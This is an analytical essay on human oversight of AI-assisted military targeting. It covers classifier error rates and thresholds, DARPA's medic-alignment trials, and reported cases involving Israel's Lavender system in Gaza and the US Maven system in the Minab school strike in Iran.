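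Scores can go wrong like this even when the classifier performs well in testing. Suppose it finds 90 percent of launchers and wrongly marks 3 percent of other vehicles as launchers. On a test set of 1,000 images, half of them launchers, it marks 450 launchers and 15 other vehicles, so 97 percent of its nominations are correct. In the valley, only ten of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers, so the same error rates produce nine correct nominations and about 30 wrong ones. An expert can demand a test set with a realistic share of launchers, but can only guess what that share will be in a future war.

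The rule also assumes that people can put both harms on one scale, and that the harms stay the same from case to case. Many people would refuse to say how many lost supply trucks equal a dead family. Even for those who accept the comparison, F and M vary with the situation. A strike may also damage the farmhouse, whether or not the truck is a launcher. If C is that extra harm, striking does less expected harm only when (1 − p)F + C < pM, or p > (F + C) / (F + M). With F = 4, M = 1 and C = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the rule no longer favors striking the truck with a score of 0.85. If C is as large as M, no score is high enough. If headquarters sets a fixed threshold, the decision ignores harm to the farmhouse unless another check accounts for it.

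The rule compares only two options, but the staff in the first section had a third, which was to send a drone for another look. If the drone settles the question, the only harm from waiting is what the launcher might do in the meantime. At four to one, looking again is the best choice for a truck with a score of 0.85 if that harm is less than 0.6 of the harm from missing a launcher. The law of war also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, so a second look may be compulsory even when firing is the better choice by this calculation.

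Developers can also build the ratio into training, by penalising the network nine times as heavily when it calls a harmless vehicle a launcher. The network's scores are then no longer probabilities. An ideally trained network would give a score of 0.5 to a vehicle with a 0.9 chance of being a launcher. A commander who didn't know this might also set the threshold at 0.9, which would demand a probability of almost 0.99. She would be counting the same moral judgment twice, and would miss launchers she meant to strike. An officer who helps choose the ratio therefore needs to find out whether the developers have already built it into training.

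### Tests, limits and corrections

An officer can make the tests harder by choosing bad weather, half-hidden vehicles and local farm machinery, though she can't include tricks the enemy hasn't invented yet. She can also ask for more test images and for the two error rates separately. If the classifier wrongly marks none of 300 harmless vehicles, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level). In the valley, that could mean ten false positives alongside nine launchers. To lower the upper limit to 0.1 percent, the testers would need about 3,000 harmless vehicles with no false positives.

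Testing also protects people only if somebody acts on the results. The US Army did not act adequately on the results of its Patriot tests before 2003. An expert who attends the tests but can't delay the system or change the manual has little influence on what happens later.

Limits on place and time can make up for a crude profile. Moyes argues that the commander of such a system doesn't know exactly where or when it will apply force, so its users must control the location and duration of each use. A lawyer could confine the launcher hunt to one stretch of road between two and four in the morning, when farmers are under curfew, though she can't make them obey it.

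Operators' corrections are the last human contribution to training. Lowrance and colleagues, whose US Army War College paper described the softmax scores, recommend adding missed targets to the training set once analysts find them, adding false positives as examples of what not to mark, and storing uncertain cases for review. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, says operators can in principle check whether a classifier identified a vehicle correctly and retrain it if it didn't. It treats language models that help with intelligence analysis and planning as a different and harder problem.

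Retraining a network on reviewers' corrections helps only if the corrections are accurate. In the third section's example, software nominated 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewers approved 70 of the wrong ones and rejected 45 of the right ones. If developers retrained the network on those decisions, 115 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong, compared with 100 for the software alone. An expert could insist on evidence from after the strike before a correction enters the training set, though by then it would be too late to help whoever was in the truck. Even with good evidence, the retrained classifier may make new mistakes, so somebody has to run the tests again.

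### Santoro's proposal

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argued in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute that these early choices matter more than anyone's approval of a particular strike. He disputes, in important respects, the common view that higher stakes make a human in the loop more necessary. People can often see errors and revisit decisions when stakes are low, but in combat they have little time, incomplete information and perhaps no way to undo the result. He therefore considers last-minute overrides the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors.

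Santoro's proposal starts from the same trade-off as the threshold. Nobody can eliminate both false positives and missed threats, so somebody has to decide how to balance them. Santoro doubts that individual operators under pressure can do this consistently. He wants the balance decided in advance, in line with doctrine, the rules of engagement, and legal and political accountability. He illustrates this with a white van that may carry explosives. He would also extend the military's existing distinctions between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to the people who design and buy such systems.

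Santoro wants to keep people in operations as "vigilant monitors of system performance" who look for strange outputs or a drift in what the system attacks, and step in when they find a systemic failure. He describes design and monitoring as complementary and believes both fit the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He rejects the idea that a rushed operator with no more information than the system can be the main safeguard against individual errors. He leaves open whether an operator who happened to see a child beside the truck could still call off that one attack.

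His account of monitoring fits the Patriot evidence fairly well, since a supervisor with hours to look for a pattern can do more than one with seconds to judge a track. His assumption about information is weaker. The analyst who suspected irrigation pipe at first had no more information than the software, but she could send a drone to check. Holbrook's participants did badly with only a fading memory to go on, which supports Santoro's view of reviewers who have no evidence of their own. An army could therefore give its reviewers more evidence.

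Santoro also replies to people who say that combat is too varied for any model to learn. He asks why one stressed operator would do better in a situation that is too new for a model with extensive training data. Often she wouldn't, but a person can sometimes recognize that she doesn't understand what she is looking at, and hold fire. The classifier in the valley can't do this unless its developers build it in, for example by adding an "unknown" category or a test for unusual images. These would catch some new situations, though probably not all.

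Another drawback of Santoro's consistency is that a bad ratio chosen by a committee affects every strike by every unit that uses the software until someone notices, whereas an operator's bad call usually affects one strike. But the committee can correct its mistake everywhere with one update, while an army may need months to retrain hundreds of operators. So the case for settling the balance early is strongest when the army collects evidence about its errors and is willing to act on it.

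Neither Santoro nor Lowrance and colleagues make the much stronger claim that no one need be involved in operations once a military expert has helped to train the algorithm. Lowrance and colleagues reserve the final authorisation for a person. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) lists design constraints and life-cycle oversight alongside meaningful human control. James Baker's remark that a human is always in the loop, because a human writes the code, sounds closer to the stronger claim, but it concerns who counts as being in the loop and leaves open how much control is enough.

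The stronger claim would be hard to defend. An officer can attend every labelling session without having the power to change a label, raise the threshold or stop the release, in which case her presence would not affect which trucks the army hits. Even an officer with these powers would have used them before the truck arrived at the barn.

### Building judgment into software

In the late 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed the "ethical governor", an early attempt to put human judgment into the weapon itself. He named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. People would write the law of war and the rules of engagement into the software as constraints. When another part of the robot proposed an attack, the governor would block it if it broke any of these constraints.

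The design states its constraints explicitly, so a lawyer could read and challenge them before anyone deployed the robot. But a rule against attacking civilians only helps if the robot can tell who is a civilian. A robot that mistakes irrigation pipe for rocket tubes could attack civilians despite the rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, cite Arkin, who favours autonomous weapons in principle but still lists "daunting problems" that engineers would have to solve before one could comply with the law.

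Lowrance and colleagues instead use rules to decide how much checking people should do. Their controller bases this on the classifier's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets on a dial from 0 to 100. They chose a dial because commanders would struggle to express the risk they accept as a threshold on a classifier's score. If confidence and risk tolerance are both low, people verify every stage. If both are high, software runs everything up to the final authorisation. At the moderate setting, software also runs the earlier stages, but a person must inspect the output if the software's confidence or its assessment of the risk to civilians and friendly troops fails a strict test.

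The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, the dial is at 33, which counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and the classifier's confidence is 66, half "moderate" and half "high". Four rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule sets human involvement at minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1), and the controller averages the four values. If the designer had set the rules at 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the average would be 0.5, so people would have a moderate role. A result below 0.25 would mean minimum involvement, and one above 0.75 maximum.

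A commander can adjust this dial to the mission more easily than a balance fixed during design. Lowrance and colleagues expect her to turn it down in a city full of civilians and up when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. In the threshold rule, F is large in the first case and M is large in the second. But a single dial doesn't record whether she set it because of F or M, and it changes how many people check a target, not how harmful a mistake would be.

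The bigger weakness is that the controller relies on the classifier's own confidence. All 30 false positives in the valley had scores of at least 0.8, so a tolerant commander's settings might let them through the early checks. The final officer would then have to catch them, and the experiments on approval give little reason to expect that an officer without independent evidence would do so. Lowrance and colleagues have published a design and list experiments with it as future work.

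### Copying how a particular person decides

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tried to copy people's judgment directly. DARPA (2022) announced the In the Moment programme for decisions with no single right answer, noting that two experienced leaders may choose differently in the same situation. Its trials have mostly concerned triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first, rather than targeting. The researchers measure how a particular medic makes hard choices, adjust software to choose similarly, and test whether the medic is then more willing to delegate decisions to it.

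In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) measured medics' "attributes", the traits that lead people to different choices. One attribute is how strongly a medic favours saving as many lives as possible over treating the most badly hurt person. Participants answered short questions, called probes, by choosing between courses of action for two casualties. The researchers turned each person's answers into a probability distribution instead of an average, because a medic who always chooses a compromise and one who swings between extremes could have the same average but very different distributions.

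The researchers then produced a distribution for the software's answers and measured the gap between the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average distance of each distribution from an equal mixture of both. Identical distributions give 0, and, on the usual scale, distributions with no overlap give 1. In a simplified case, if a medic chose to save the larger group 80 percent of the time and the software did so 50 percent of the time, the divergence would be about 0.07. Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 probes per person for an accurate profile, but they used far fewer, about 12 for each attribute in one study and six in the next.

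The software company Kitware built some of the decision-makers. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains that a large language model rates how well each option reflects the attributes, and a formula then picks the option closest to the target profile. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than another patient, so the unadjusted software prioritizes the thief. Software set to give heavy weight to moral desert (what a patient deserves) would presumably prioritize the other patient.

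*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) scores as correct whichever option lies closest to the target profile. The score therefore measures agreement with a person or an invented profile, not whether the choice was medically or morally right. This may be the best anyone can do when experts really disagree, but it would be a poor measure for questions that have a right answer, such as whether the truck holds rockets or pipe.

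The trials found some effect on trust. Cohn and colleagues first tested 32 medics, nurses and doctors and found no significant relation between alignment and trust. After they changed the scenarios, closer alignment predicted trust and willingness to delegate for the attribute about saving lives, but not for one about patients' quality of life. They then rescored the same data with a new method and found the relation for both attributes. That is encouraging, but rescoring existing data gives weaker evidence than running a new experiment.

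In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report later results from 64 military medical personnel. The attributes included how far people favour their own unit and how far they protect themselves. Participants chose aligned software over an unadjusted version 85 percent of the time, which matches the goal Kitware gives for the programme's second phase. They had to pick one of the two, so the figure doesn't show how many would rather have kept the decision themselves. The correlation between alignment and trust ratings was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

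Britain ran its own trials using the programme's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Medics judged decisions that appeared to come from a lead medic, and learned only afterwards that an AI had made them. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, described the trials in a March 2026 announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, but gave no results.

DARPA wants to do more than advise medics. According to Kitware, the second phase, which began in April 2025, aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation" and extends the work to cybersecurity. Cohn and colleagues suggest that their methods could also apply to rules of engagement. In targeting, researchers could measure how bad a commander considers a wrong strike (F) relative to a missed launcher (M). If she spares vehicles with a true probability of 0.85 of being launchers and strikes those at 0.95, her choices imply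 that she considers a wrong strike between 5.7 and 19 times as bad as a missed launcher. Researchers could give the software that ratio so that it weighs the two errors roughly as she does.

They would also be copying any prejudice in her past decisions. And she might trust the software for the wrong reason. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust, but *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that before delegating, a person has to consider the accuracy of the system's beliefs and the actions open to it as well as shared values. Software with exactly the commander's ratio would still strike a farmer if it mistook his pipe for rocket tubes. She might be less likely to check, because its other decisions had looked so much like hers.

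### Planning the mission

Developers train a classifier for many possible operations, usually without knowing when or where an army will use it. Planning also takes place before the strike, but it concerns a specific operation. The commander knows the terrain, the season, the position of her own troops and perhaps when local farmers work, and she can use that knowledge to limit the area, choose the weapon or decide not to use the system at all.

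The Dutch government has defended a "wider loop" in which, as Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, commanders exercise meaningful human control over an autonomous weapon when they plan its use. They choose the objective, assess the risk to civilians, and decide whether to activate the weapon under those conditions. This fits the way armies already work, because staffs settle much of a planned attack long before anyone fires. Planning an attack also requires much more of people than helping to train the classifier, because a commander has to judge a specific use of the weapon.

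Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that the approach has some use for deliberate targeting, when the army knows in advance that a military objective exists and where it is. They consider it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, because the weapon then attacks things the planners didn't know would be there. They worry most about places with civilians, because a state owes those civilians a duty of care throughout the attack, but none of its agents can influence what happens once the weapon is active. Loitering munitions make this problem worse, since the conditions that justified launching one may change while it circles. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also objected that the wider loop doesn't adequately capture the human control that the law of war requires.

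The seriousness of the objection depends largely on how long the weapon operates without supervision. If civilian vehicles stop at the barn at random, once an hour on average, the chance that at least one arrives within 20 seconds of the last human check is about 0.6 percent. The chance rises to 3 percent within two minutes, 86 percent within two hours, and almost 100 percent within six hours. A commander can reasonably rely on what she knew when she activated the weapon if she plans a two-minute attack on a known launcher, but not if she releases a drone to hunt for six hours, however carefully she planned.

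Amoroso and Tamburrini would vary the required human role with the target, the place and the weapon's abilities. By default, a person would choose each target, perhaps from a program's suggestions. If people had already selected the target during planning, someone would only need to approve the attack after confirming that nothing had changed to make it unlawful. They might accept supervision with a veto for systems such as Phalanx that defend occupied sites and vehicles. They want training that makes operators aware of a system's limits and software that can explain its recommendations, but say that neither is a "panacea". They would require more human control over each attack if the system loiters, learns or works in a swarm, because planners can predict less of what it will do.

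## The three roles in Gaza and Iran

Israel used software to help choose targets in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States did the same in Iran from February 2026. Both militaries say that people decided what to strike. Judging those claims means asking who shaped each system beforehand, who approved and supervised the strikes, and where errors entered. Most of the answers come from soldiers and officials who spoke anonymously, so it matters how many people made each claim and whether anyone else could check it.

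### Three systems in Gaza

The fullest account of the Israeli systems is *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. It reports the testimony of six intelligence officers who used AI to generate targets during the war. They described Lavender, a system that rated people, and Where's Daddy?, which alerted officers when a marked person entered his family's home. An earlier +972 investigation had described Gospel, which lists buildings to attack.

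The journalist Yuval Abraham told GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that he has two kinds of sources: whistleblowers, and insiders who talk openly because they think everything the army does in this war is justified. If the six included both kinds, their agreement counts for more, because the second kind has no obvious motive to embarrass the army.

Human Rights Watch (2024) studied the systems separately, using officers' public statements, interviews, media reports and data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. It confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does. It also found articles from 2020 and 2023 on the military's website about a tool closely resembling Gospel. But it could not document when or where the military used any of these tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence.

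Outsiders know least about Gospel. A former intelligence officer quoted in The Conversation called it "a mass assassination factory". According to media reports cited by Human Rights Watch, its lists included tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian buildings attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. A reviewer who checked only whether Gospel had found the right tower block would not have needed to ask why the army wanted to hit it.

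### Who counted as a militant

Before the war, Israeli officers who wanted to kill someone in his home had to cross-check evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find out where he lived and establish when he was there. After Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed around 1,200 people, the army made every member of the military wing a target. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, and the army used Lavender to find them.

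Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". The developers of the launcher classifier had labelled examples of both launchers and harmless vehicles, but in this method developers start with a list of people they believe to be militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The program finds features that are more common on the list than in the general population, and gives high ratings to other people who share them. In a book, the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

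This process can work well if the starting list is accurate and the features distinguish militants from civilians. Human Rights Watch thinks it relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork", which is too harsh on the method in general, but both conditions were doubtful in Gaza. People in a war change phones and addresses because bombs have destroyed their homes, and a civilian may share a chat group with militants because they are his cousins.

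The starting list had problems too. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A mistake like this also affects people who are not on the list. If the program learns from an ambulance dispatcher's calls, it may give high ratings to other people who make similar calls.

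Someone also had to choose the rating threshold for attacking a person. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that commanders constantly demanded more targets. On days when too few people had high enough ratings, the officers attacked at a lower threshold. In the English text republished by Transcend Media Service as *Lavender* (2024), four of the officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people, about 1.6 percent of Gaza's population. B. described that as a peak and said the number kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

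### What the 10 percent figure measured

Officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. The often repeated statement that Lavender was wrong 10 percent of the time comes from this check.

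If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone could put the true error rate anywhere from about 7 to 14 percent. That would mean between 2,600 and 5,200 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Even this range depends on assumptions beyond the check itself.

The check's result depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation. If they used the same loose definition as the people who trained the system, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification. The result also applies only to the threshold in force at the time, and Abraham's sources describe one check and many changes of threshold. In an invented example, a high threshold marks 20,000 people, 10 percent of them wrongly. If the army then lowers it and adds 17,000 people with weaker ratings, 30 percent of them wrongly, the list contains 7,100 errors, or 19 percent, even though the original check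 was sound.

The sample also did not measure whether the target was in the house when the bomb fell. The officers said the army sometimes bombed a house at night when the target was not there, because nobody had verified his location in real time.

### Approval in twenty seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, checking only that the target was a man. The armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The check could catch only that kind of error. It would miss the error B. described as most common, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to another man, perhaps his son or older brother.

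Lack of time may not fully explain such thin reviews. B. said he handled dozens of targets a day, and even 60 of them at 20 seconds each would take only 20 minutes. He presumably had other work, including the separate check on expected civilian deaths. Still, 50 analysts working eight-hour days could have given all 37,000 people ten minutes each in just over two weeks. Senior targets received far more scrutiny in earlier wars, but ten minutes would have been enough to consider who was carrying the phone. One officer told Abraham that a junior militant was not worth the effort, and that he was willing to accept the errors.

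B. also gave a better reason for relying on the machine. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in the unit, including him, had lost people on 7 October. Grief and anger could distort a reviewer's judgment, so a fair assessment of Lavender would compare it with those reviewers, not calm ones. But the people who set the threshold and demanded more targets were under the same strain, and their choices affected thousands of cases at once.

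The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It denied having a kill list and described the system as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its tools only help officers, and that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that attacking it would be lawful. It also said that Hamas places its fighters and military assets among civilians, and Abraham's sources partly agreed.

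The military and the officers contradict each other most directly over whether analysts examined each target independently. The military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if units ignored the directives, but the officers said the army had approved the shortcut. Records of a few hundred reviews, showing how long each took and what the analyst opened, would do much to settle the question. Without them, the only evidence for the 20 seconds, the 37,000 people and the sample check is anonymous testimony, and the account of the training data comes from a single source.

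### What someone else could have changed

Even by the officers' account, a human was in the loop. Officers approved the men Lavender had marked, and Where's Daddy? then sent an alert to an officer, who marked the house for bombing. The army had already made the choices that determined who died: how to define a militant, where to set the threshold and how many civilians it was willing to kill.

Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. In earlier wars, it had permitted none for operatives of that rank. For a battalion or brigade commander, it sometimes permitted more than 100. The officers also said the army preferred unguided bombs for junior targets because guided ones were expensive and in short supply.

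Suppose the army bombs 100 houses, ten of the targets are wrongly identified, and each bomb kills five civilians besides the target. The strikes kill 510 civilians, including the ten misidentified men. A perfect reviewer would stop the ten wrong strikes and save 60 people, or about 12 percent of the civilian dead. The other 450 would still die in strikes on correctly identified targets. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that, if the officers described the policy accurately, better identification would have done little for most of the families.

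The estimates of civilian harm also had errors. Abraham's sources said that software miscounted the people in each house. Human Rights Watch found data online that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and appeared to relate to projecting civilian deaths from attacks. Its population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm how the military used this data, but a planner relying on it could badly underestimate how many people were sheltering in a block after a mass evacuation.

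With time and access to the raw intelligence, a more careful reviewer could have caught many of the misidentifications caused by borrowed phones. But rejecting a strike on a correctly identified junior operative, asleep beside his children, would have meant overruling the army's policy.

A supervisor with authority could have stopped the drift in the threshold by raising it again and ordering a new sample check before resuming the strikes. The change was visible from a desk, since B. noticed when police officers and civil defence workers began to appear. Someone watching individual attacks could have insisted on confirmation that the man was at home.

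A different trainer could have kept civil defence workers off the starting list and added people known to be civilians as counterexamples. Abraham's source, who was close to the training team, objected to the loose definition, but the data was still used for training. A trainer could not have changed the limit on civilian deaths, which the army set during the first weeks of the war. Commanders could have lowered it without changing the software.

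### Iran and the human decision

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, acknowledged "a variety of advanced AI tools" (quoted in Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School Kills About 175*) while promising that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

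The assurance of a human in the loop doesn't specify what that person saw. Bloomberg reporters spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation of one strike for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. The officials said that staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. Analysts, lawyers and commanders traditionally then review the targets. The White House wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalise the targets. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks, according to an Atlantic article that the Russian news site 72news.ru summarised in November 2026.

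### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, which was on the American target list. Iranian officials and journalists have given different death tolls.

| Source of the figure | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
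| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, March | No total | 150 students |
| Iranian officials, March | 168 to 180 | Mostly girls aged 7 to 12 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 students |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The ambassador's figure comes from Reuters (2026), and the higher March totals come from Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In that article, the journalist Banafsheh Zand pointed out that only regime sources had confirmed any number, and asked why local people spoke of 65 dead boys at a girls' school. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes the prosecutor's later breakdown, which lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. On this evidence, the strike most likely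 killed around 150 people, most of them children, though the United States had not confirmed any toll in March.

In March, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Cooper's command. By October, officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had not publicly explained the strike.

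### Old data, hurried review or AI

Old data is the best-supported cause. Just Security explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target because it had once belonged to the naval base next door. Satellite images show a fence between the two by 2016, and painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error was probably to blame, and two sources told Reuters that staff appeared to have used outdated intelligence. The two reports may share anonymous sources, but anyone can check the changes to the building by buying the satellite images.

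One American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019, according to Bloomberg. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the old label stayed in place and staff later fed it into Maven.

There is also substantial evidence of poor human review, though most of it comes from anonymous officials. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Cooper's command had gone from ten such specialists to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials did not know whether it would have revealed the mistake.

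Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the target-development platform contained alerts (summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that some staff expected Maven to flag stale information, and that it was unclear why. Perhaps the alerts were in a different program, or senior officers dismissed them while junior staff assumed that silence meant the data was current. Adding a check might help if staff assumed that one already existed, but more alerts won't help much if officers ignored the ones they had.

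No published evidence shows that AI misidentified the school. People had labeled the building as military long before the campaign, and the software appears to have passed that label on. The investigators reportedly criticized overreliance on AI, meaning that staff trusted Maven to do a check they should have done themselves. This is close to automation bias, but participants in Holbrook's experiment deferred to a machine that contradicted them, while the staff in Florida reportedly relied on Maven to flag an error, which it did not do.

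Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and has already caught some anomalies. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans, not AI, because people had curated the stale data. They are right about the source of the error, but their account does little to explain why it went uncorrected. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms let planners flag old data and request newer images, so if outdated data was the cause, someone failed to configure the platform properly.

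It is also unclear whether Maven made the strike more likely. Bloomberg's sources said the site was one of the recommended first-day targets, but did not say whether software or staff moved it up the list. An order to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day might have led to a strike on the school even if staff had kept the list on paper.

In Minab, unlike in Gaza, an ordinary reviewer could probably have prevented the deaths without challenging any policy. A recent image would have shown a school, and the Pentagon did not want to bomb one. A developer or data manager could also have prevented the deaths by connecting the analyst's 2019 note to the targeting database, or by blocking any target whose imagery was more than a year old.

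A supervisor whose screen still labelled the target a "military compound" would have had no reason to stop the first missile, but she might have been able to stop the second. A photo caption in the Fox News article mentions reports that the strikes came about 40 minutes apart. If so, a person watching live images of the damage had far longer than any Patriot crew to realise what the building was. Bloomberg's account gives no interval, and the Pentagon has not said who was watching.

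### The missing comparison

Nobody can tell from either campaign whether AI made targeting more or less accurate. In Gaza, the army introduced Lavender's lists at about the same time as it made junior militants targets and raised the permitted number of civilian deaths. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 Palestinians killed in the first six weeks, but nobody can separate the software's effect on that toll from the effect of the policies. Under the same policies but without Lavender, the army might have killed fewer people because it found fewer targets, or it might have bombed with even less information.

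The error rate of the Iranian campaign can't be calculated from one known school among 13,000 targets. The Minab strike became known because so many children died in a building that anyone could identify. If the Americans mistook an empty warehouse for an arms depot, probably nobody outside the military would ever find out. American forces have also made such mistakes without any reported help from AI, as when they misidentified a target in Kabul in August 2021 and killed ten civilians.

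Single cases are more useful for refuting general claims. If B. told the truth, an army can require approval for every strike and still have officers who check only the target's sex. That would refute the claim that approval guarantees scrutiny, but it wouldn't show how often approval fails. Minab likewise refutes the claim that a precise weapon and several layers of review are enough to prevent a strike on a school, whatever part AI turns out to have played.

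To measure the value of each role, researchers would need the number of nominations and refusals, each day's threshold, the evidence each reviewer opened, and an honest assessment after each strike. Armies could also test the roles without waiting for another war by giving old target files, including some for sites that have since become schools or clinics, to analysts who don't know the answers. Half the analysts would get 20 seconds per file, and the other half would get ten minutes and a fresh satellite image. The test would have to exclude Minab because analysts would recognise it.

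## Whether a decision to kill can be made in advance

The officers themselves said that approval in Gaza sometimes added little to choices the army had already made. An army might conclude that it can drop approval, make the early choices with great care, test the system thoroughly, and then let the system attack whatever meets the conditions.

One argument against deciding in advance is that, before deployment, people can judge only kinds of case, such as any vehicle that the classifier scores above 0.8. An attack hits a particular truck on a particular afternoon, and something nobody foresaw may make that attack a mistake. Only a person involved at the time can notice this, so good training can't replace judgment at the moment of attack.

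The other argument is moral, and it would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. Killing someone is permissible only if somebody has weighed the reasons for taking that particular life. The people who train a system weigh only types of target, so their judgment can't replace the approval of each attack.

### The white van

Santoro, who would put the decisive human judgment in the design stage, disputes the argument from knowledge. His article for the Modern War Institute gives the example of soldiers who know little more than that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Any white van they see may be harmless or may carry explosives, so they have to rely on context, such as when the van appears, how it moves and whether the driver behaves as local people usually do. Defenders of human approval say that nobody can write such judgments down in advance. Santoro replies that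 cues systematic enough to guide a person can, in principle, be put into a model.

Some invented numbers show why this is a good reply. Suppose one white van in 200 carries explosives. Loaded vans are five times as likely as ordinary ones to turn away from a checkpoint, four times as likely to stop on a road that convoys use, and five times as likely to have a driver who gets out and looks around. If the cues are independent, seeing all three multiplies the odds that a van is loaded by 100, from 1 to 199 up to 100 to 199, which is still only about one chance in three. A gunner who hasn't slept may treat three suspicious signs as near certainty, while software calculates the odds correctly every time, provided someone has measured the ratios.

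Now suppose the driver is looking for a way to a hospital because his wife is in labour in the back. That explains all three cues. A soldier who hears her cry out will realise that the cues no longer mean much, because they mattered only as signs that the driver feared a search. A model with no input for the cry still puts the chance at one in three. Developers could add childbirth, then funerals and breakdowns, but the list has no natural end. Santoro's reply works for cues that recur, but the cry may never come up again. The soldier can still use it because she understands why the other cues mattered.

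In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a general version of this point, arguing that nobody can reduce human moral judgment to a list of rules and that even a sophisticated robot therefore can't reproduce it. This is a better objection to Arkin's ethical governor than to software that learns from examples. Nobody gave the large language models in Maven a list of rules for interpreting a scene, and such a model might well connect the cry with the detour if it received the sound. Missing what a person would notice is therefore a limit of systems that receive only a picture, not of machines in general, and a person who receives only the same picture is hardly better placed.

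### Facts that don't show in the picture

Santoro's other reply, that a stressed operator is as likely as a model to make mistakes in new situations, is largely right about things that look new. If it snows in the valley for the first time in years, or the enemy changes its camouflage nets, both the classifier's scores and a tired analyst's guesses become unreliable. A test for unusual images can catch many of these cases, and a rule made in advance, such as "hold fire and send another drone", will then do better than anyone's judgment under stress.

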